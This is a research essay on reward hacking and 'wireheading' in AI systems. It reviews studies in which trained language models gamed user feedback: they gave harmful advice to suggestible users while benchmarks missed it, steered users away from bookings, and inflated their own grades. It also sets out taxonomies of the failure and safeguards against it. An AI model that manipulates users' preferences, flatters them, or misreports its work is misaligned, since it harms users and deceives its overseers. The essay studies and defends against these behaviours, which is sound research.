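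Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rated encouragement highly, and others who didn't. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily persuaded and the rest as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It had to treat the two groups differently to get the full reward from both.

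In one test, a restaurant owner called Mateo confessed that he had shouted at his staff and his wife. The researchers gave the model the same confession with two different profiles, one describing Mateo as independent and the other as suggestible. The model told the suggestible Mateo to shout more, but it praised the independent one for his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger.

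The model could also identify gameable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the researchers made the gameable users like red and the others like blue, and the model learned to target the gameable ones even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In versions where the opening messages differed subtly or not at all, a second exchange gave the model enough information to guess which users were gameable. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were then harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

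Standard tests mostly missed this. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users, and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A benchmark without gameable users can't detect misbehavior that the model shows only with them.

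Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the problem was getting better. Having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before training often helped. The versions tested used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the vetoed conversations as bad examples, and none was clearly best.

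In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring, it said they could be and suggested trying a trailer before buying a festival pass. This is harder to catch than a false booking claim, because the user never arrives at a cinema and discovers there is no ticket.

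The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to find and exploit gameable users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many real people are like them. In the simulation, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices reliably led to a good experience. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow influence. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Wen and others as evidence that the effect isn't confined to simulated users. In that study, training on human feedback taught models to convince real people of wrong answers.

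### What flattery does to real people

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how real people respond to flattering chatbots. The researchers chose how the chatbots behaved, so the experiments don't show whether a model would learn to flatter from people's responses.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that flattery raises ratings. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one about invented disputes and one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 had 2,405 participants, according to Lee's Korean essay *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026).

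Some of this effect may be a penalty for disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a deliberately objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47, but the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from the flattering ones. Training a model on such ratings would discourage bluntness but do little to make it more flattering than chatbots already are.

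Ratings also depend on when people give them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. On average, people found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typical of AI training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

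Flattery also changes beliefs. Cheng and colleagues asked participants who had discussed their own conflict with one of two chatbots to rate how far they were in the right, on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than those who had talked to the other, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This lower willingness need not be a change in preferences, because people who have come to think they did nothing wrong may want to be fair just as much as before.

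*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this can happen even to a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind number sequences, and the chatbot picks examples that fit their current guess instead of drawing them from the true rule. If the guess allows ten sequences and the true, broader rule allows 100, each example is ten times as likely under the guess. If the person assumes the examples are a fair sample, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the guess by ten, and three multiply them by 1,000. The person becomes nearly certain of the guess without getting any closer to the truth.

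But advice from a flattering chatbot can still be better than none. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people 30 kinds of decision to make and found that AI advice on average moved them away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts he surveyed had predicted otherwise. The chatbot flattered people and favoured arguments for what they already thought, but the information it gave outweighed this. Making it more sycophantic weakened the effect. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because they compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, while Schwardmann measured how far people moved from their initial leanings.

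### Does flattery change what people want?

The best evidence on preferences comes from trials that lasted several weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The usual preference for taking such matters to friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

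In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to value its objective advice. But Schwardmann's participants didn't prefer more sycophancy. People may want different things from a conversation about a troubled friendship than from help with a decision.

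*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift, though it did not test flattery specifically. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preference for whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human.

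Kirk and colleagues found that wanting and liking can diverge in people too, as neuroscientists suspect they did in Olds's rats. As the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots faded, users grew sadder about the conversations ending and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve their mental or social health. An agent scored on how much people enjoy each conversation would gain less and less from relationship-seeking, but an agent scored on whether people come back might keep gaining from it.

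These changes in what people want are modest, and all concern the chatbot itself. Some may come from changed beliefs. Someone who talks to an AI and finds it more sympathetic than expected has learned something about AI, and may choose it again for the same reasons as before.

### A model that marks its own work

A rating can go wrong even when no person is involved, as Africa and Ting show with language models that grade themselves. They trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An external measure scored the answers. For the summaries, this was word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

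The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the external score was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also gave itself a grade, but the reward ignored it. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "honest" and "selfgrade" conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward.

Suppose the largest reward is 1, honest work earns at most r on average, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. Always claiming full marks earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Doing one honest task and then claiming full marks earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 − r less, whatever γ is. Gradual shaping increases the total reward only over a long enough horizon, but this kind of cheating increases it immediately.

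The results largely fit the prediction. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded the average score by about 0.92 on summaries and by about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

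However, the incentive explains only part of the 0.92 gap. The models were already overconfident in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing, with a gap on summaries of about 0.55. The reward added the remaining 0.37 or so, through higher grades, worse summaries or both. Cheating was also easy, since the model only had to write a higher number. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist cheating or cheat more subtly.

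An agent that changes the rating and not the preference is doing something close to classic wireheading, except that it gives itself the grade instead of tampering with a reward signal. People's preferences don't change because they aren't part of the calculation.

### What a demonstration would need

None of these studies shows naive wireheading of a person. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to exploit its users, but the users were programs whose tastes the researchers had written into a prompt. They call this "feedback gaming" because they think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. The trials with real people did find shifts in preference, but the researchers had chosen the chatbot's behaviour. The new preference was also easy but not trivial to satisfy, because someone who wants to talk to a chatbot needs a continuing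 supply, like Parfit's addict.

A demonstration would have to combine the two kinds of study. Researchers would train or build a system to satisfy real people's preferences, and the system would have to start changing those preferences without being told to. They would need to measure what people wanted before and after, and compare any changes with those in similar people the system had left alone. To rule out a false belief or a passing mood, they would have to tell the participants everything the system had done, wait a few weeks and ask them again what they wanted.

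Researchers would also have to show that the new preference was satisfied whatever the system did. They could test this by switching the system off. A person who cares only that light is fast would still be satisfied, while a person attached to a chatbot would miss it. The system should also choose preferences because they are easy to satisfy, so if the researchers blocked one trivial wish, it should steer people towards another.

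Nobody could ethically run this experiment on preferences that matter, but a small version might be possible. Users of an exercise app could set their own daily goals, and the app's reward would be the share of goals they meet. Naive wireheading would mean that users came to want only something already true, such as having the app on their phone. The researchers couldn't rely on the goals users entered, because a user who enters an easy goal while still hoping to run five kilometres has changed only what they report.

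## How the terms are confused, and questions that tell the cases apart

An exercise app could get its users to enter easier goals while they still hope to run five kilometres, or get them to give up that hope. It could also leave its users alone and overwrite its own score. Writers on AI safety have used "wireheading" for all three, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what has changed or what the system would do next.

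### One word for several acts

A short AISafety.info introduction uses "wireheading" both for an AI that turns up its own reward and for one that drugs humans to make them happy. It correctly classes both as outer misalignment, meaning that the objective the designers wrote down doesn't match what they wanted, but the two agents would behave very differently. The first has no reason to act on people, except perhaps to stop them interfering, while the second must act on them to reach its goal. Naive wireheading fits neither sense, because it doesn't require tampering with a reward signal or making people feel good.

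Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, define wireheading as an agent deliberately editing its own motives, or its own picture of the world, to make its goals easier to attain. They then imagine an AI that starts by making people happy in conventional ways and later decides it could do better with heroin "or a more exotic method of wireheading". By their definition this isn't wireheading, because the AI edits other people's motives and not its own. They discuss the case under "representation drift", their term for an agent's concepts shifting as it learns, because the AI's idea of happiness has changed.

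Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, use "wireheading" to mean changing what a person prefers, so it happens entirely within the user. The AI need not be cheating or even misaligned. They respond to an earlier warning that an agent whose reward comes from a human may have reason to coerce or harm that human, and reply that coercion isn't needed. They argue that an agent whose rewards match the person's true utility will still change the person's preferences, and that the person gradually loses control of their future.

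*Value learners & wireheading* uses "wireheading" in yet another sense. It concerns agents that learn their utility function as they go while humans correct them, and the "wireheading risk" is that an agent will influence those humans.

The phrase "easier to satisfy" has been stretched in the same way. Herd and colleagues apply a version of it to a machine's own goals. Armstrong applied it to the human in *Heroin model*, despite the objection that addicts might want more heroin than the AI could supply. The phrase fits the wish about the speed of light exactly but can be plainly wrong for gradual shaping.

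Suppose an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob mainly wants to be left alone, which the AI can always do, earning 10 points a step. In this variation on the original example, the conversion is permanent and the AI can find new conspiracy theories only 60% of the time, so influenced Bob is harder to satisfy than natural Bob. But he gives 100 points when he gets what he wants and −100 when he doesn't, which averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points a step. Converting him loses the AI 100 points, but it will still do so if it plans at least 13 steps ahead. It gains because Bob's ratings have become more extreme.

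### Is the person a measuring instrument?

Armstrong tried to define the term in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019). He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. He thinks it clearly wireheads if it rewrites its internal reward counter, sets all the world's barometers to read high, builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, or threatens the humans who decide its reward. He doesn't think filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a clear case, although that outcome is also unwanted.

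From such examples, Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing the goal its designers had in mind, it manipulates a narrow channel that they intended as a measure of the goal, and the channel stops measuring it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing it measures. Teaching to the test is usually not wireheading, since a teacher would drill pupils anyway. Armstrong also doubts that the word fits an agent that learned to circle and hit the same targets forever in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because the game contains little besides boating and hitting targets. The same behavior in a corner of a city-building game would be closer to wireheading.

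Under this definition, a person can be the channel, as the threatened humans show. If the kitchen robot's designers wanted a kitchen that would please the owner, the owner's wishes are like a barometer, and a robot that replaces them with a wish about light is wireheading. But suppose an AI's goal is to satisfy everyone's preferences, and it rewrites all of them. Armstrong says that a single dome around the planet wouldn't count as wireheading, because the dome covers as much as the goal does. By the same reasoning, it is unclear whether rewriting everyone's preferences would count, though rewriting one owner's does.

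Armstrong accepts that there will be borderline cases, since one can imagine the small domes growing until they merge. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That is a fair point about how an AI would behave, but it doesn't rule out borderline cases with people, who can be changed one at a time.

Tom Everitt replied to Armstrong's post that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He uses "reward hacking" as the broad category for cases where the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward. He divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. An agent may tamper with its reward function, its observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. Of the attempts to clarify the terms, only his lists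 a change in the human's preferences as a separate type.

Gaming and tampering are still hard to tell apart when a person is part of the process. A robot that makes its owner care only about light has modified the process, so it is tampering, but it has also followed a badly written rule exactly, which sounds like gaming. A robot that hides the plates could be gaming a rating that misses what is in the cupboard, or tampering with what the owner observes. The heroin AI's classification depends on who is judging, because under the AI's own model of the human, the reward it observes is the true one and it has modified nothing.

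### Lists that leave the person out

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, gives four categories in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*:

- In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way that the designers didn't intend.
- In reward function input tampering, it feeds the reward function false inputs, for example by interfering with a sensor.
- In reward function tampering, it changes the reward function.
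- In wireheading, it sets the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm.

Gao mainly separates specification gaming, which he describes as caring about the real world in the wrong way, from the other three categories, which are ways of not caring about it. He doesn't mention a change in the human in any of the four. Which category such a change belongs to depends on how one describes the kitchen. If the owner's preferences are the reward function, rewriting them is reward function tampering. If the designer wrote a fixed rule about satisfied preferences, and the owner is part of the world that the rule describes, rewriting the owner's preferences is specification gaming. If the owner types a number that goes straight to the learning algorithm, frightening them into typing a 10 is closest to wireheading.

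Even the classic case, the delusion box, is hard to classify. It fits two of Gao's entries because, in Ring and Orseau's model, the reward is part of the observation that the box rewrites. Hibbard likened the box to the rat's lever, but Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) lists wireheading and delusion boxes as separate problems.

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) deliberately leave the person out, except to write the first reward function. They diagram the agent and its surroundings, with arrows showing what affects what. The agent is supposed to act only on the state of the environment, but it may also corrupt its reward signal, its reward function, its observations, the way it generates observations, its beliefs, or its rule for updating beliefs. They mention assistance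 games, in which a human keeps correcting the agent, but set them aside.

By Majha and colleagues' definition, an agent that acts only on the state of the environment doesn't wirehead. Someone who lives with the agent is presumably part of that state, so changing what this person wants would be specification gaming, which Majha and colleagues conjecture is the only other kind of misalignment. Mitelut and colleagues call the same act wireheading.

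### Five questions

*Value learners & wireheading* describes an older test that comes close to what is needed. An agent has to pick out the 9s from a set of handwritten digits, and it scores its plans by the utility function it expects to have after humans have corrected it. This design gives an agent a reason to learn its goal. A drone that has to deliver a sandwich, but doesn't yet know whether the customer is at home or at work, would see no benefit in finding out if it judged by its present, undecided goal. The test is to imagine that the digit-sorting agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If the agent would expect to gain by pressing the button, the design has a problem, even though the agent only sorts pictures.

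The button test is useful for detecting problems. It would flag the AI that makes people care only about light, the heroin AI, the AI that converts Bob, and a chatbot that works for high ratings. But it can't tell these cases apart, and it doesn't apply to the delusion box, where no human is involved.

The five questions in the table come from comparing the cases and are not in any of the taxonomies above. "Harder to satisfy" means the agent would succeed less often with the new preference than with the old one.

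| Case | Does the person's preference change? | Would the agent still act if the new preference were harder to satisfy? | Does the target depend on what is trivially true? | Would scoring by the earlier preferences stop it? | Does it need a long horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only long enough to recover the cost of the change |
| Heroin | Yes, but not according to the AI | Yes | No | No, because the AI misreads them | No |
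| Conspiracy theories | Yes | Yes, if it still earned more reward | No | Yes | Yes, three steps or more |
| User rating | No | There is no new preference | No | No, because they are the same as the later ones | No |
| Delusion box | No person is involved | There is no new preference | No | No, because the score ignores them | Only long enough to reach the box |

The answers describe pure cases. A chatbot that earns high ratings through flattery may also change what its users want, but it would flatter them even if their wants stayed the same.

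The second answer for the speed of light assumes that the agent scores each preference 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it is not. On other scales, the agent might prefer to give someone an intense wish that is sometimes frustrated. The result would resemble Parfit's addict, which is outside the strict definition of naive wireheading.

Herd and colleagues show why it matters whether a choice is judged by present or later preferences. They describe an implant that would make every moment ecstatic and pause only for physical needs. A person who judges the offer by their present goals refuses it, while one who adds up all the future reward accepts. An agent that scores the speed-of-light plan by what the owner wants this morning is like the person who refuses.

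The heroin AI already scores its plan by what it takes to be the human's fixed preferences. It misreads those preferences, so telling it to use the earlier ones changes nothing. In the user-rating case, the owner wants clean plates both before and after the robot hides the dirty ones. Scoring the robot on the plates themselves would stop it from hiding them, but that changes what the score measures, and it would work equally well with the owner's earlier or later preferences.

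The last answer for the delusion box agrees with an experiment by Majha and colleagues. Simulated agents searched grids of between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 squares for a square that dispensed reward. One blue square replaced the agent's reward signal with the largest number the software could safely handle, about 10 million billion. The agents sometimes failed to notice the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square.

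### Differences in kind and in degree

The commenter who introduced the speed-of-light example claimed that naive wireheading and the heroin case are quite different technical problems in terms of what the AI would do. One way to check this is to offer both agents the same choices.

If each agent can get a person addicted to a drug but can't keep them supplied, the naive wireheader won't addict the person. The heroin AI will, because it judges by how desperately the person seeks the drug.

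Now suppose each agent can make the person care only about the speed of light. The naive wireheader makes the change. The heroin AI would look at whether the changed person seeks more of the treatment or avoids it. Someone who cares only about the speed of light has no reason to do either, so the AI infers indifference, which scores 0 in Armstrong's model. Leaving alone a person who mildly avoids the treatment scores 1, so the AI doesn't make the change.

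The two agents choose differently both times. They differ in kind, since giving either of them a longer horizon or more options wouldn't turn it into the other. The result depends on Armstrong's scale, which behaviour alone can't justify. A different starting assumption could reverse either of the heroin AI's choices, but the ease of satisfying the new preference still wouldn't decide them.

Naive wireheading and gradual shaping are much closer to each other. Suppose the kitchen robot's score each week is the share of the owner's wishes that it satisfies that week, and it has three plans, with invented scores. It can clean as usual, scoring 0.6 a week. It can lower the owner's standard, scoring 0.4 a week for four weeks while the owner grumbles and 0.8 a week after that. Or it can spend ten weeks making the owner care only about light, scoring 0 with a filthy kitchen during that time and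 1 a week from then on.

| Weeks the robot plans ahead | Clean as usual | Lower the standard | Make the owner care only about light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 26 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 16 |
| 52 | 31.2 | 40 | 42 |

The same robot with the same objective cleans if it plans for a month, shapes its owner by lowering the owner's standard if it plans for half a year, and becomes a naive wireheader, making the owner care only about light, if it plans for a year. If nobody has invented a way to make people care only about light, the robot that plans for a year also lowers the standard. So the two failures differ in degree, depending on the available actions and the planning horizon.

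The same case can be both naive wireheading and gradual shaping, because the first term describes the preference a person ends up with and the second describes how they came to have it. For example, a robot would have done both if it lowered its owner's standards for the kitchen slightly each week until the owner was content with any kitchen.

The user-rating case most resembles the delusion box. If a camera judged the kitchen instead of the owner, hiding the plates would work just as well, but there would be nobody whose wants the agent could change. Armstrong's idea of a narrow channel covers both cases well, since an owner who gives a rating at the door is acting as a sensor. The practical difference is that the owner, unlike a sensor, can open the cupboard.

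### Does the mechanism matter if the result is the same?

Armstrong saw no relevant difference between addicting someone to heroin and making their preferences easier to satisfy, and he expected heroin to be only a first step. But the commenter had limited the claim to predictions about the AI and left open whether either result was better.

Mitelut and colleagues extend the case for looking at results. They see recommender systems that polarise their users and language models that flatter or deceive as having essentially the same effect: they make people simpler and reduce their control over the world. In their simulations, the AI agents told the truth and never coerced anyone, but agents that could affect people's values still changed those values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on those people.

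One reader of Armstrong's definition asked why anyone would separate wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking. On this view, they all optimise a stand-in for the real goal and have the same remedies. Designers can find a reward that matches the real goal, or use several rewards whose weight declines, so that an agent gains little by abusing any one of them. Another reader answered that different failures might need different remedies. The table supports the second reader, since scoring by earlier preferences stops the agent in only two of the five cases.

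The results aren't the same in every case either. The person who cares only about light would be content if the AI broke down, whereas the addict would be desperate. In the original version of Bob's example, he returns to his natural state when the AI stops showing him conspiracy theories. The owner with plates in the cupboard could put any loss right by looking inside. Someone who ranks the cases purely by harm would still have to separate these, and would probably put the hidden plates far below the rest.

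The argument from results is most convincing for the two cases Armstrong and the commenter were discussing, the addict and the person who cares only about light. Both have lost nearly everything they used to care about, and it is hard to see why either should mind which kind of reasoning led the AI to do this to them.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to estimate how their actions affect people's control over their own lives, and to be heavily penalised for reducing it. If that worked, one measure would cover many mechanisms, and the distinctions between them would matter less. But the AI would have to recognise when people lose control. If an AI like the one in the heroin model judged control by how freely people pursue what they seem to want, it could watch an addict search for heroin and detect no loss.

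## Which safeguards stop which failure

The kitchen robot rewrites its owner's wishes because the new wishes will determine its score. The most direct safeguard is to score every plan by what the owner wants now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation. An agent planning at step k maximises

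the sum, over all later steps t, of R(S(t); Θ(k))

Here S(t) is the state of the world at step t, and Θ(k) is the reward function in force when the agent makes its plan. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses Θ(t) instead, so it scores each step by the reward function in force at that step. With Θ(k), the robot in the one-day example cleans, because editing the owner has no value under the owner's morning preferences.

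### Why the motive disappears

Everitt and colleagues analyse this design with causal influence diagrams, which use squares for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For an ordinary agent, one such chain runs from its action to the next reward function and then to the next reward. The new rule removes this chain by making later rewards depend on the present reward function, which was set before the agent acted. A diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

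Tomorrow the robot will plan again using the owner's preferences at that time, so if those preferences change, the robot's behavior will change too. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to keep its owner's preferences as they are. It might throw away a magazine that could persuade the owner to relax about grease. A robot that plans as if it would follow today's preferences forever doesn't have this reason.

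Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world where the agent should deliver diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and delivering everything. An agent that protects its present reward function avoids the user and delivers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and delivers diamonds as intended.

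These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A reward function written in code may meet this condition, but human preferences don't, because people act on what they want. Suppose the robot could turn the owner's wish for a clean kitchen into an obsession. The owner would then scrub alongside the robot, and the kitchen would more often be clean by evening, which raises the robot's score even by the preferences the owner had that morning. Scoring by present preferences therefore removes the motive to make people easy to satisfy, but it can leave a motive to change what they want so that they help with the task.

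### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter version, the initial-reward objective, which scores the whole interaction by the person's preferences at the start:

U_IR = the sum, over steps t from 0 to H − 1, of R_θ(0)(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

A developer comes close to this by learning a model of a user's preferences once and then training an agent on it.

If Bob is in his natural state at the start, this objective protects him, because the AI never shows him conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing them to him. If he returns to his natural state by chance, the AI turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, because it still values each theory at 100. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob what he wants from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more theories as long as the AI keeps him influenced.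 An agent that switched to Bob's current preferences at each step would stop if he recovered, but until then it would keep showing him the theories that prevent his recovery.

Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, does worse under this objective than under the real-time one, which leaves him alone. The AI encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although he now values each step at −10. Nothing limits how miserable he could become, because his later feelings don't enter the score. The AI has no motive to change Derek's preferences in themselves, but they change as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

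Neither version protects the human in the heroin model, because the AI already scores its plans by preferences it assumes are fixed, U(++,−). A diagram of the AI's beliefs would have no arrow from the dose to the human's preferences, so a designer who checked it would find nothing wrong.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

An agent that learns preferences as it goes needs a learning process that it can't push towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. One of the two methods Everitt and colleagues describe is direct learning, as in an assistance game, where the agent treats everything the user says or does as evidence about a reward function that is already fixed. The agent's only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. This can still go wrong, since an agent might interrogate its user by force.

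The designer has to supply a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any evidence, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback given the reward function and what the agent has done. The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes the true reward function. Designers often assume that users are Boltzmann-rational, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with.

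The heroin AI makes this error even though it meets the formal condition of being unable to influence what it learns. It has worked out how the human would respond in either case, so it will believe in U(++,−) whatever it does. The condition stops an agent from steering its beliefs but doesn't make them correct.

The other approach uses counterfactual preferences. The designer chooses a safe policy, such as asking the user what they want and doing nothing else. The agent works out which reward function the learning process would have produced under that policy, and maximises it. In the grid world, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it delivers diamonds. The designer doesn't have to describe what tampered feedback looks like, but the agent has to predict accurately how the user would have behaved.

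This could even protect the human in the heroin model. If the safe policy is to leave the human alone, the AI only sees them mildly avoid heroin. As calculated earlier, U(−) then has a probability of at least 82%, and the AI doesn't force the dose, although it still assumes that people are rational. But this works only if the AI learns from nothing else. If it also learns from hospital records how addicts behave after a dose, and takes that behaviour as evidence of what this human wants, it arrives at U(++,−) again. Nor does this prevent ordinary misreadings, since a tired owner leaves the greasy pan in the sink under the safe policy too.

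The method can also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. Suppose the robot cooks with fennel and the owner discovers that they love it. Under the safe policy, the owner would never have tasted fennel, and the robot would have kept acting on the preferences they had when they had no opinion about it.

### Forbidding actions that rig the evidence

Everitt and Hutter leave the agent's objective alone and restrict its actions. Their chess agent makes two predictions about its reward sensor. B is what it expects the sensor to show, allowing for any tampering. C is what the sensor would show if it were honest, given the agent's present beliefs about the principal's utility function. The agent may take an action only if, in every state s that could follow,

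B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every possible reading r

In the lost position, only the false utility function predicts an honest reading of 1, so C gives that reading a probability of 1/3. If the agent has set the sensor to 1, B gives that reading a probability of 1. These probabilities differ, so the agent is not allowed to set the sensor this way. It is still allowed to lose with an honest sensor, but it no longer gains by doing so.

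Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the value of an action becomes

V(a) = the sum, over s and u, of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The sensor reading no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The designer doesn't need to list forbidden tricks, because the test compares two predictions the agent already makes. In a small simulation with five situations and four sensor settings, an ordinary agent always chose the setting that showed the maximum reward. For most parameter values, the agent restricted by the test could choose only the honest sensor.

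If we treat the owner's expressed satisfaction as the reading, the same test covers several of the robot's options. The robot's beliefs about the owner make satisfaction with a filthy kitchen very unlikely, but an owner who cared only about light would be satisfied with one. Those beliefs also predict a rating of 3 where an owner who hasn't seen the plates in the cupboard would give a 9. The test forbids the robot from causing either mismatch. It would also forbid nudging Diana towards exercise, because it treats every change in a person's judgement as tampering.

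The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and it requires the two predictions to match exactly whenever the sensor is accurate. No robot could predict a real owner that precisely, so the exact rule would forbid almost every action. A looser rule would allow small mismatches, which are what gradual shaping consists of. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much mismatch the method can tolerate.

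One suggestion is to set the agent's initial beliefs from a few situations that the designer knows to be honest. For the heroin AI, the choice of situations determines whether the test allows a forced dose. If the initial beliefs come only from the human who has been left alone, they give at most an 18% probability that the human will desperately seek heroin after a forced dose. The AI predicts this with certainty, so the test forbids the dose. The test allows the dose if the initial beliefs already include how addicts behave, because the predictions then agree.

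Everitt and colleagues treat cases like the hidden plates, where false information reaches the reward function, as a separate problem. One of their solutions builds on Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. A robot that hid the plates would know where they are, so hiding them wouldn't raise its score. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and someone has to define a clean kitchen without relying on the owner's rating. Developers who keep the rating are left with measures such as filtering the training data, which only partly worked on language models.

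### Letting preferences take their own course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the difficulty of saying which preferences people ought to have. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and a person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agent gets credit for what it achieves by every route except through the delicate part:

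score(a) = the expected return if the agent takes action a, while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

The designer has to specify how the delicate part would have developed. They can simulate a trusted policy, write a rule for how people's preferences normally drift, or hold preferences at their present value. The last option is close to scoring by present preferences.

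Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less reassuring for preferences, because an agent that has changed someone's preferences by accident then treats the new preferences as its starting point.

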